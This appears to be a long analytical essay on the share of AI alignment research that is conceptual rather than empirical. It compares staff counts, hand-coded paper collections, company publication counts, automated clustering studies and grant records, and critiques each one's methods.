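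"Safety by construction" is harder to classify because its largest agenda, guaranteed-safe AI, involves a lot of mathematics but also software and benchmarks. That agenda aims for systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification. If the whole branch counts as theory, the share rises to 7.3 percent. More than a third of that share comes from a single estimate, the 10 to 100 FTEs for guaranteed-safe AI.

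These wider figures are close to the 2.0 and 6.6 percent from McAleese's table. The agreement is a little reassuring, but both counts rely on guesses from public information about many of the same people.

The most experimental parts of the review also include essays. The entry on emergent misalignment, which covers experiments like Betley and colleagues' insecure code experiment, includes an essay on how a future AI might reason its way to different goals. An entry on interpretability includes a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. The review gives no figures for individual papers, so nobody can add up the time spent on these pieces.

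Theory has 65 of the 772 links, or 8.4 percent, a much larger share than it has of the FTEs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* lists only 18 papers for iterative alignment, fewer than a third as many items as theory has, even though iterative alignment has more than 500 FTEs. One reason is that the compilers picked links to show what each agenda is about, and describing a small agenda takes nearly as many links as describing a large one. They also count a blog post by one person the same as an experimental paper with thirty authors. And teams that train commercial models publish little of what they do. The links are therefore a poor measure of effort, though they give a fair idea of what someone new to the field would find to read.

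### What the "general approach" tags measure

Many entries carry a tag called "general approach", which resembles a split between empirical and conceptual work. The tag comes from a grid in Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research*. The grid's rows are three ways of doing research, and its columns are three levels of difficulty that the research is meant to deal with.

In Arb Research's explanation of the rows, engineering means improving a system by iterating over its outputs. Behaviorist science studies how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, and cognitivist science studies the algorithms that produce those outputs. Arb Research adds a fourth approach, maths and philosophy, which provides concepts for the other three.

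The columns are the average case, the pessimistic case and the worst case. In the average case, models' written reasoning reflects what they are doing, and ordinary training mostly gives them the intended goals. In the worst case, models seek power, conceal their aims from the start, and coordinate in ways that people can't detect. The pessimistic case falls between these two.

Ngo's grid puts agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal algorithms, in the same cognitivist row. Both aim to understand how a mind works. But an interpretability researcher alters parts of a trained network and measures the effect, while someone in agent foundations usually works on definitions and proofs. The review has the same feature:

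| Agenda | Approach | Case | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Cognitivist | Worst | Mathematical argument about systems that modify themselves |
| Reverse engineering | Cognitivist | Worst | Experiments on the parts of a trained network |
| Control | Engineering and behavioral | Worst | Tests of ways to monitor a model that may be hostile |
| Emergent misalignment | Behaviorist | Pessimistic | Experiments that retrain models |
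| Aligning what? | Behavioral and cognitive | Mixed | Mostly essays on institutions, cultures and groups of agents |
| High-actuation spaces | Maths and philosophy | Pessimistic | Argument based on category theory |

Tiling agents and reverse engineering have identical tags. If we counted "cognitivist" work as conceptual, reverse engineering alone would add 100 to 200 FTEs and more than quadruple the theory total. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) is also tagged "cognitive", though its researchers use quick experimental tools to look for hidden goals in models. The columns don't reliably identify conceptual work either, since control research is aimed at the worst case but is nearly all experimental.

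The maths and philosophy tag comes closest to the wide sense of "conceptual". But it leaves out tiling agents and combines proof with informal argument, so it can't measure the conceptual share in the narrow sense. The grid sorts research by what people want to understand and how bad a situation they are preparing for, not by what supports their conclusions.

### Comparing the three editions

The 2023, 2024 and 2025 reviews can't be used to identify a trend in theory's share, because too much changed between editions.

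The number of links rose from about 200 to 300 to 800. Arb Research attributes the increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20 percent a year. At that rate, 300 links in 2024 would have become about 360 in 2025, and most of the other 440 would have come from the more thorough search. If that search found more experimental papers than theoretical ones, theory's share of the links would have fallen even if the mix of research had not changed.

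The compilers also changed the categories. In 2024 the main division was between controlling AI systems and understanding them, and in 2025 it was between black-box and white-box work. They defined agendas less by the prominent people behind them and more by type of solution. They gave evaluations a branch of their own and added the multi-agent branch, which includes an agenda called "theory for aligning multiple AIs" with 10 FTEs. Counting that agenda as theory would raise the 2025 share from 2.2 to 2.7 percent. Moving a single entry could therefore produce a change between editions that readers would easily mistake for growth in theory.

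Individual entries are hard to follow across editions for the same reason. In 2023 Timaeus had its own entry, with 10 FTEs. In 2025 it is one of several names under learning dynamics and developmental interpretability, which has 10 to 50. Gavin put prosaic alignment at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, and its nearest equivalent in 2025 is iterative alignment, at more than 500. The estimate changed, and probably the definition too, since it is unlikely that half the people who train commercial models left in those two years. If everything else stays at the 2025 midpoints, replacing 1,000 with 500 raises theory's share from 1.4 to 1.7 percent.

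According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the taxonomy is specific to 2025 and will need adapting in later years. To measure a trend properly, someone would have to re-sort all three sets of links by one rule. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. One of the compilers told a commenter that they were thinking of updating the review in real time instead of once a year.

### Work that is hard to write up

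The compilers tried to include early-stage research, but they write that "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about. They also left out most of what circulates in private documents and chat groups.

Leaving out unpublished work probably hides more conceptual work than empirical work. An experiment tends to produce something that fits in a paper, even when the result is disappointing. Someone trying to work out what it would mean for an AI system to be trustworthy may spend a year on notes and conversations before having anything to publish, and may give up without publishing. Leaving out strategy has a similar effect, since much of the argument about how AI could cause a catastrophe might count as strategy.

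Other omissions, by contrast, make the empirical share look smaller than it is. AI companies keep many experiments to themselves, and Arb Research used only public information. The search terms would also miss experimenters who work on reliability or robustness without using the word "alignment". Because the compilers went through all of the Alignment Forum, they probably caught more informal argument than a search of journals and conferences would have.

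Theory's share would be much larger only if the review missed many theorists. At the midpoints, theory has about 44 of 2,007 FTEs. Raising its share to 5 percent would take another 60 theorists, which is more than the review found, and raising it to 10 percent would take about 175. Missing 60 is conceivable if many independent researchers and students work on theory without publishing. Missing 175 would mean that the compilers overlooked four out of every five theorists, even though they read the forum where theorists mostly post and asked 50 researchers to check the draft.

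## Papers read and coded by people

Sorting papers by a written rule avoids the guesswork in counts of staff and agendas, and other people can check the result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, come closest to measuring the split this way. They coded 383 papers on AI safety by whether the main conclusions came from theory or from data. By their figures, theory accounts for between a fifth and a third of the papers, around ten times its share of the staff in McAleese's table or the shallow review. Much of that gap probably comes from which papers they set out to find.

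### From 2,783 candidates to 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word linked to a stage in a system's life, from design to deletion. The last condition can't have excluded much, since "model", "data" and "system" all satisfied it. The databases returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, following citations from paper to paper, starting with 11 influential ones.

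They then screened the titles and abstracts and read the remaining papers in full. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, those that applied only to one narrow use, and those whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. They kept about one candidate in seven. The motivation criterion may have excluded a larger share of philosophical papers than of experimental ones, because an essay on what "aligned" should mean can be motivated by something other than the need for an algorithm.

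Under their rule, a paper is theoretical if its main conclusions come from theoretical analysis, proofs, philosophical argument, a literature review or an untested conceptual framework. It is applied if they come from empirical evidence. "Theoretical" therefore means roughly "conceptual" in the wide sense, plus literature reviews.

To apply the rule, they added their own keywords to each paper, such as "theoretical" or "algorithm", and merged the keywords into categories as they went along. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias but think the effect is minimal because there are so many papers. But having more papers doesn't reduce this bias much, because coders who tend to call borderline papers applied will do so at the same rate in a sample of 383 as in one of 40.

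### A fifth or a third

One of their charts divides papers by the rule and by whether they propose a concrete algorithm:

| | No algorithm | Algorithm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, without evaluation | 49 | 15 | 64 |
| Applied, with evaluation | 25 | 102 | 127 |
| Total | 74 | 117 | 191 |

Theoretical papers make up a third of this total, and most of them offer general frameworks or recommendations. Four out of five applied papers test an algorithm.

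The chart's cells add up to 191, only about half of the 383 papers in the collection. The caption says some papers appear in more than one cell, but double counting would make the total too large. At least 192 papers are therefore missing from the chart, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't explain why. If all the missing papers are applied work, theory's share of the whole collection falls to 17 percent. The dataset is public, so a recount could establish the actual share.

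Kasirzadeh (2025) reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for a general audience, that roughly two-thirds of the papers "propose or empirically test concrete mitigation techniques". That matches the 127 papers out of 191, but the wording would also cover papers that propose a technique without testing it, so the figure isn't the share of papers that are empirical.

In another chart, each paper is listed under one of ten methods, and this time the counts add up to 383. The last column below is an interpretation of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe each method.

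| Method | Papers | Share | Conclusions rest mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied algorithms | 115 | 30.0% | Data |
| Simulated agents | 86 | 22.5% | Data |
| Analysis frameworks, including benchmarks | 48 | 12.5% | Mixed |
| Theoretical algorithms | 34 | 8.9% | Proof |
| Theoretical frameworks | 24 | 6.3% | Argument and proof |
| Design frameworks | 21 | 5.5% | Mixed |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 21 | 5.5% | Data |
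| Philosophical | 15 | 3.9% | Argument |
| Literature reviews | 12 | 3.1% | Other papers |
| Real-world testing | 7 | 1.8% | Data |

Theoretical algorithms, theoretical frameworks and philosophy account for 73 papers, a conceptual share of 19 percent in the wide sense. Adding literature reviews raises the share to 22 percent, and adding design frameworks as well raises it to 28 percent. The four methods that rely on data account for 60 percent of the papers, so theory can't exceed 40 percent even if every mixed paper counts as theory.

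In the narrow sense, the conceptual share is 4 percent if only philosophy is counted and 10 percent if all the theoretical frameworks are included. The true figure should lie between the two, because many of the frameworks use mathematics to study idealised rational agents. For example, *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by MIRI researchers and others, examines whether an agent with goals would let people correct it.

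Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that about 10 percent of the collection offers algorithms with proofs, often without experiments. These papers are the theoretical algorithms. Some of the proofs put a limit on an algorithm's error, and others show that a system can satisfy a set of constraints. One paper on self-driving vehicles uses a Lyapunov function, a mathematical quantity that engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. This work is formal theory, but it concerns algorithms that could run in a car and has little in common with logical induction. Nearly half of the 73 papers are theoretical algorithms, so the 19 percent is a poor measure of how much theory there is in alignment.

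### A wider field at an earlier date

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also labeled the papers by the risk they address, giving some papers more than one label. The largest group, 110 of the 475 labels, is for noise and outliers. These papers deal with problems like keeping a classifier accurate when some of its training examples are mislabeled, which few alignment researchers would count as part of their field.

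Two groups come closer to alignment. "Lack of control enforcement", with 57 labels, includes agents whose goals differ from what people want. "Undesirable behaviour", with 20, includes agents that rewrite their own code, agents that tamper with their own reward, and arguments about existential risk. The paper has no table that breaks down risks by method, but it describes the work on undesirable behaviour almost entirely as proofs and theoretical arguments. Suppose that no paper belongs to both groups and that all 20 papers on undesirable behaviour are conceptual in the wide sense. The conceptual share of the two groups together is then 26 percent if none of the other 57 papers are conceptual, and 40 percent if those 57 divide like the collection as a whole. Because the search was broad, papers on other subjects may obscure a good deal of alignment theory in the overall figures.

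Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that AI safety is about much more than extinction, and they cite the abundance of ordinary engineering work as evidence. That work exists, but its share of the total is high in large part because they searched for "robust", a word that statisticians and control engineers use all the time. A search for "superintelligence" would have found much more philosophical papers.

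The collection also contains nothing from 2024 or later, so it omits the work that followed Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. McAleese's counts suggest that theory's share of staff has fallen since 2022. If the mix of papers has changed in the same way, a search today would probably find a smaller share of theory.

Leaving out the forums has the opposite effect. The review excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and it includes preprints only from the snowball sample. The collection has 73 conceptual papers in the wide sense and 310 others. If conceptual work was half as likely as other work to reach the databases, the true ratio is 146 to 310, and the conceptual share is 32 percent. If it was a quarter as likely, the share is 48 percent. I invented these two likelihoods, but adamShimi's remark that machine learning venues almost never published conceptual alignment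 research suggests that the real difference could be at least as large.

### An expanded collection in 2026

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, later expanded their original collection of 383 safety papers to 1,780 to compare research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. The 1,397 new papers, with a closing date of 9 July 2025, came from a list of 35 organizations and programmes and from individual researchers.

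This largely fixes the problem with dates, but almost four-fifths of the collection now depends on who is on the list. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, which mostly run experiments, as well as MIRI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for philosophy and economics at Oxford. Dropping the last three would reduce the amount of theory in the collection even if the field hadn't changed. The compilers acknowledge the risk of selection bias. They again left out blog posts, because posts usually lack useful metadata.

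One of them then labeled all the papers from their titles and abstracts, going through them in random order and seeing the categories in a new order each time. Each paper could get up to three labels. "Theoretical foundations", one of the eight groups of safety methods, covers philosophy and mathematics, including decision theory and corrigibility. Robustness is still the most prominent group.

The "theoretical foundations" group doesn't measure the conceptual share, because the eight groups describe what a method is for and conceptual papers can fall into most of them. Formal verification is under monitoring, normative work on value alignment is under reward modelling, and frameworks for supervising very capable systems are under control. A coder could also give an experimental paper a theoretical label as one of its three. The original review classified papers by what their conclusions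 rest on, which was better suited to measuring the split between empirical and conceptual work.

### What the AI companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It aimed to identify research that companies leave undone, so that funders could avoid paying for work that would happen anyway. It included technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, a broader category than alignment, and gave each paper the single label that fitted best.

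| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
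| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 80 | 100% |

No category is reserved for theory. Agent foundations falls under "safety by design", along with AI systems that come with formal guarantees and AI modelled closely on the human brain. If both papers in that category are conceptual in the wide sense, the conceptual share is 2.5 percent. The power-seeking category also covers arguments about why AI systems might seek power, and adding all three of its papers raises the share to 6 percent. Some work on human feedback concerns debate and other schemes that are still largely speculative. If a tenth of the 31 papers on human feedback rest on argument or proof, adding them raises the share to 10 percent.

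There are so few papers that moving one into "safety by design" would raise the lowest estimate from 2.5 to 3.75 percent. Delaney and colleagues labeled papers from their titles and abstracts, then used a language model to check the labels and changed some as a result.

Missing papers are a bigger worry. The web page for IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* summarizes the first version, which counted 61 papers. Errors in the search code had left some out, and correcting them in September 2024 raised the total by almost a third. The corrected count still misses relevant work. A paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author from the company, and the search of preprints also required particular words in the title. Google DeepMind has published research on how AI agents cooperate, yet the count for multi-agent safety is zero, partly because a title like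 "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of those words. The search could miss a philosophical paper with an unusual title for the same reason.

Like the shallow review, the count misses experiments that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to withhold some research on robustness in particular, because it could help people attack their models. The count also leaves out blog posts, which may lower the conceptual share because blogs are a natural place for informal argument.

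Even a complete count would cover only three companies, and companies have reasons to prefer experiments. Work on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful within months. Delaney and colleagues don't expect safety by design to make current or near-future products more useful, and they name it as one of three areas where progress may be slow without outside support. A low count of conceptual papers at these companies is therefore weak evidence that such papers are rare elsewhere.

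In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) later combined the collection's Anthropic and OpenAI papers with records from a large bibliographic database. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, up to March 2025. They define alignment as work on models after the initial training stage, such as fine-tuning and learning from feedback, which would hardly cover an essay on what alignment should aim for.

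### Samples that fix the share in advance

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, has registered a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers, chosen at random within four areas: training on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. None of these areas is conceptual, so the conceptual share of the sample will be about zero regardless of how much of the field is conceptual. Adding a conceptual area, with all five the same size, would raise the share to 20 percent, but that figure wouldn't measure the field's conceptual share either.

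Drawing 30 papers at random from the whole field wouldn't be much better. If 2 percent of all papers were conceptual, the sample would contain no conceptual papers more than half the time. Even if 7 percent were, it would contain none about one time in nine.

The plan is better suited to studying how experimenters report their work. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers alone. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie calculates that the true rate of such checks is unlikely to be above 28 percent and concludes that they can't be common in alignment research. That seems a fair reading for the four areas, though ten papers is a small sample. The conclusion doesn't extend to theory, which has no experiments to repeat.

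*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what alignment researchers mean by "human values". It starts from four heavily cited papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). All four report experiments on training AI systems to do what people want. Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers that cite them, sorted these by number of citations, and set aside any that mentioned value alignment only in passing. They read and annotated the remaining 94 by hand.

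Most of the 94 papers don't define values and rely on people's preferences instead. This suggests that much of the literature on training with human feedback does without conceptual work, even where the subject seems to demand it. It isn't evidence of how much conceptual work the rest of the field does. Someone writing about self-modifying agents has little reason to cite a paper on training chatbots, and nobody writing before 2017 could have cited any of the four. Requiring papers to treat values as a central concern may have brought in some philosophers who would otherwise have been missed, but only those who cite the experimental work. If Smart and colleagues had started from *Corrigibility* and three papers like it, most of their sample would probably have been theory.

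## Papers sorted by software

Nearly all projects that use software to sort papers sort them by topic, which doesn't reliably show whether a paper relies on experiment, proof or argument. The topics closest to conceptual work make up about 60 percent of a 2022 collection of mostly forum posts, but about 2 percent of the safety papers at ten large conferences.

### Clustering and classification

Clustering starts without any categories. A language model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. An algorithm then looks for groups of nearby vectors. A common one, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. People name the groups only afterwards, by looking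 at what each one contains.

In classification, people define the categories first, and a model then assigns each paper to one, usually from the title and abstract alone. Some classifiers learn from labeled examples. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes one whose developers wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, kept those with a precision of at least 74 percent, and used them to give the training papers rough labels. More recent projects mostly skip the training and put the category definitions in a language model's prompt.

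Clusters tend to follow subject matter. *Whose fairness?* (2026) compared clusters of 692 abstracts on AI bias with five subject areas that people had assigned. One cluster contained 87 percent of the papers on health. The overall match scored 0.53, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the match expected by chance.

Clustering might also separate proofs from experiments, since their abstracts use different words, but the models that produce the vectors aren't designed for that. SPECTER, a popular one, was trained partly on citations, so it tends to place papers that cite each other close together. A proof and an experiment about AI debate probably cite much of the same work, so they may end up close together too.

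Other researchers have clustered papers by citations alone. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched a citation map of science for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, then read titles and abstracts and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers. They also found a cluster on AI risks and the future of AI, which they put in an appendix because it was less technical. That cluster probably contained most of the informal argument.

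### A map of the field in 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to cluster alignment research itself. They scraped 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, along with reports, interview transcripts, newsletter summaries, wiki entries and 23 books. They clustered only the forum posts and arXiv papers.

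They used SPECTER to turn the title and abstract of each preprint, or the title and first few paragraphs of each post, into a vector of 768 numbers. They then used k-means to sort the vectors into five clusters. They chose five by checking how much each additional cluster improved the fit, and acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. They named the clusters by looking at who had written the most in each, then checked each name against the cluster's most common words.

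| Cluster | Subject | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual foundations for the field | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment | Human preferences, and how to stop AI acting against them | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 18% |
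| AI governance | How society can manage the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12% |

Kirchner and colleagues classify the foundations, value alignment and governance clusters as theoretical and the other two clusters as applied. The theoretical clusters contain 64 percent of the items. Without governance, which isn't technical alignment research, the theoretical share falls to 59 percent, and foundations alone make up 35 percent of the remaining items. These figures are based on 3,201 items, 356 more than the number of posts and preprints in the list of sources. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

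The 59 percent is a conceptual share in the wide sense only if the topics match the methods. The two may not match, because value alignment includes methods for learning preferences from data. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar texts in a cluster don't necessarily share a methodology.

### Forum posts and preprints

Theoretical research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied research on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues show this in a chart without giving the numbers, so estimating the effect of leaving out the forum requires an assumption about how many of its posts are theoretical. If 75 percent are, then 30 percent of the preprints must be theoretical to give the overall figure of 64 percent. Counting only preprints would then give a theoretical share less than half as large.

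The number of preprints is uncertain too. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed some, because the number in their original collection fell sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing. They trained a classifier to distinguish the vectors of their 707 alignment preprints from those of 1,679 other AI papers that the preprints cited. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. They ran it on the whole artificial intelligence section of arXiv and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75 percent.

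The additions outnumber the original preprints by more than six to one. The paper doesn't report how many of the additions are about alignment, and given the classifier's quality, many may not be. The next table includes them anyway, on the assumption that they divide between theoretical and applied topics in the same proportions as the original 707.

| Theoretical share of posts (assumed) | Theoretical share of preprints | Posts and original preprints | Posts and all preprints |
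|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 64% | 52% |
| 75% | 30% | 64% | 43% |
| 80% | 15% | 64% | 33% |

The same body of research can therefore look mostly theoretical or mostly applied, depending on which texts go into the count.

Counting a post and a preprint as one item each also exaggerates the work behind the posts. Most forum posts have one author or a small team, while some preprints have more than 60 authors. The forum favours speed, so a post may be a week's notes, and some posts only announce a report that appeared elsewhere. A few people also write many of the posts. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the 988 items in the foundations cluster, and the five most prolific writers wrote or co-wrote up to 45 percent of them.

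If 75 percent of posts are theoretical and the average preprint takes twenty times as much work as the average post, the theoretical share of the work is 36 percent, rather than the 64 percent found by counting items. The ratio of twenty is invented, and counting authors wouldn't give a reliable one, since Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some people listed as authors on preprints contributed little. Some posts also set out ideas that took years to develop. But counting items is a fair measure of effort only if the ratio is close to one.

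### Larger collections, sorted by language models

More recent projects cover many more papers, but most leave out the forums. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of their 9,439 papers for words like "safety", "risk" or "evaluation", then used a language model to check whether each match was about safety or reliability. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to give each of the remaining 1,178 papers one of eight labels: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, multi-agent safety, policy, or risks after deployment.

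Strauss and colleagues' alignment label also covers deception and power-seeking, so it would include both a theorem about why agents seek power and an experiment on human feedback. They don't report checking the labels by hand, and they name different models for the same step in different places. They also call the big AI companies' work "theoretical" because it studies models in isolation from their use in the real world, a definition that would include most laboratory experiments on language models.

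*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, has better checks. It measures how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 keywords. In a test, the safety keywords caught 91 percent of known safety papers but also let through 41 percent of the papers they should have rejected. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter the results again, which reduced them from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

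Two people then checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report that the two agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 0.925 is exactly 111 out of 120, so the figure seems to be plain agreement. Gemini matched one checker in 109 cases and the other in 113. These results are reassuring about whether the papers belong in the collection, but the final labels are only "safety", "ethics" and "mixed". "Corrigibility" and "red teaming" are both safety keywords, so an essay on corrigibility counts the same way as a red-teaming experiment.

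*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers from three machine learning conferences through 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash labeled 2,328 of them as safety papers and sorted those by subdomain. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. That growth is little evidence of how much safety research is conceptual, since a growing field can keep the same mix of methods.

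The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* also sorts papers by topic. One commenter found the categories too coarse and suggested splitting adversarial robustness into different kinds of attack, but this would still not separate experiments from arguments. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and how much computing it needed. The computing score might help identify experiments, but the database's creator advises against relying much on any of the scores.

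Some reviewers have tried software but ended up sorting the papers by hand. For the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the compilers scraped more than 3,000 links and had a language model discard irrelevant ones and assign the rest to agendas. The model systematically left things out. The compilers also tried automated clustering, which "wasn't very good", and had an AI revise their list of agendas to fit the papers, with similar results. They eventually reclassified the filtered links by hand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise used clustering only to explore their papers before coding them by hand.

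### A study that records methods

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) is the nearest thing to a large count by method. It examines whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A DeepSeek model first assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second DeepSeek model removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing and coded the remaining 2,182 safety papers in detail, none of which named Black communities.

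The second model recorded each paper's topic, methods and kinds of evidence. The methods include "formal theory" and "conceptual or legal analysis", and the kinds of evidence include "formal proof" and "argument only". These are almost exactly the labels needed to measure the conceptual share, but Silva's paper doesn't report how many safety papers received them, because Silva was interested in evidence from people and deployed systems.

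In the published figures, 93.8 percent of the safety papers use automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. The remaining 6.2 percent, about 135 papers, should include every paper that rests entirely on argument or proof, so such papers make up at most 6.2 percent if the labels are right. A few of the 135 probably rely on studies of people instead. But the share of papers whose main conclusions rest on argument or proof could be higher than 6.2 percent, because a paper built around a theorem often includes a small experiment and would count as using metrics.

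The conceptual share is lower when papers are sorted by topic. Only 37 of the safety papers, or 1.7 percent, are about agent foundations. The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences stayed about the same, with about six in 2020 and eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. The number of staff at theoretical organizations also stayed about the same in McAleese's counts.

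To check the labels, Silva had Gemma 4, a model from another company, repeat the coding on a sample. Agreement between the two models was high on a paper's broad topic group (kappa 0.83) but only moderate on whether safety was central enough for the paper to stay in the study (kappa 0.46). There is no such check for the method and evidence labels, so the 93.8 percent figure depends on how one model classified papers from their titles and abstracts.

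The estimate also depends on the boundary between safety and ethics. Silva's ethics class includes 313 papers under the topic of normative and philosophical foundations. If a tenth of those are about what AI systems should be aligned with, moving them to safety and counting them with agent foundations would raise the 1.7 percent share to 3.1 percent.

The total is just as debatable. Of the papers in both Silva's collection and *Mind the Gap!* that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva's model classed only 27 percent the same way. It classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning, partly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety. Silva's collection also leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, which may contain more of the conceptual work. Silva plans to release the labels once the paper is accepted, and anyone could then count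 the papers marked "argument only".

### Whether topic can stand in for method

Until then, most large collections label papers only by topic. With Silva's figures, we can test how well two of these topics predict method. Even if all 135 papers without automated metrics were among the 761 on interpretability, 82 percent of interpretability papers would still use such metrics. Treating the whole topic as empirical is therefore a reasonable shortcut, at least for conference papers.

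The same reasoning doesn't work for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. It has only 113 papers, so all of them could be among the 135. The true number is surely lower, but the topic probably mixes empirical and conceptual work, since researchers study debate, for example, with both proofs and experiments. The label "scalable oversight" doesn't show which of these a paper contains.

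Other topics also mix conceptual and empirical work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists assistance games under black-box safety, among agendas that mostly test and train existing models. Researchers on this agenda formalise how an AI assistant that is uncertain about people's preferences could learn them, and they also build environments for training such assistants.

A paper's topic can predict its method well in most cases and still give a poor estimate of the conceptual share, because conceptual papers are rare at conferences. Suppose all 37 agent foundations papers are conceptual in the wide sense, as are 2 percent of interpretability papers, 20 percent of oversight papers and 1 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, but they keep the total within the limit of 135.

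| Topic | Papers | Conceptual papers (invented rates) | Conceptual papers found by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Interpretability | 761 | 15 | 0 |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 23 | 0 |
| All other safety topics | 1,271 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 2,182 | 88 | 37 |

Someone who counted only agent foundations papers as conceptual would classify 98 percent of the papers correctly but would report a conceptual share of 1.7 percent instead of the true 4.0 percent.

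Conceptual writing also seems to be spread across topics on the forum. Armstrong is among the five most prolific writers in four of the five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found, including agent alignment, which they call applied. He probably did not switch to a different kind of research each time he changed subject.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* sorts by something closer to method. It analyses 884 forum posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, and separates a philosophical style of writing about AI risk from a more empirical one. But the philosophical category is also about future superintelligence, and the empirical one is about misuse of current systems. Because the categories mix style with subject, an experiment on whether today's models resist being shut down would be hard to place.

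*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether AI models have the same taste in research ideas as human researchers, uses labels that depend much less on subject. It sorts papers and AI-written proposals by whether their abstracts offer a method, an empirical analysis, an artifact such as software, a theory or a position. The last two are close to formal theory and informal argument. The study covers areas such as machine learning systems and automated research, but nobody seems to have published a count of alignment papers that uses these labels.

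## Reading the split from grant records

Grant records measure money, which counts of staff and papers leave out. Nearly every entry gives a recipient and an amount, but few describe the research. The records that come closest to allowing a split are from a round of small grants on Manifund, a funding platform that publishes its grants. Conceptual work received 7 percent of the technical AI safety grants in that round and 11 percent of the money in those grants. Another 45 percent of that money went to projects whose entries don't show the kind of research involved.

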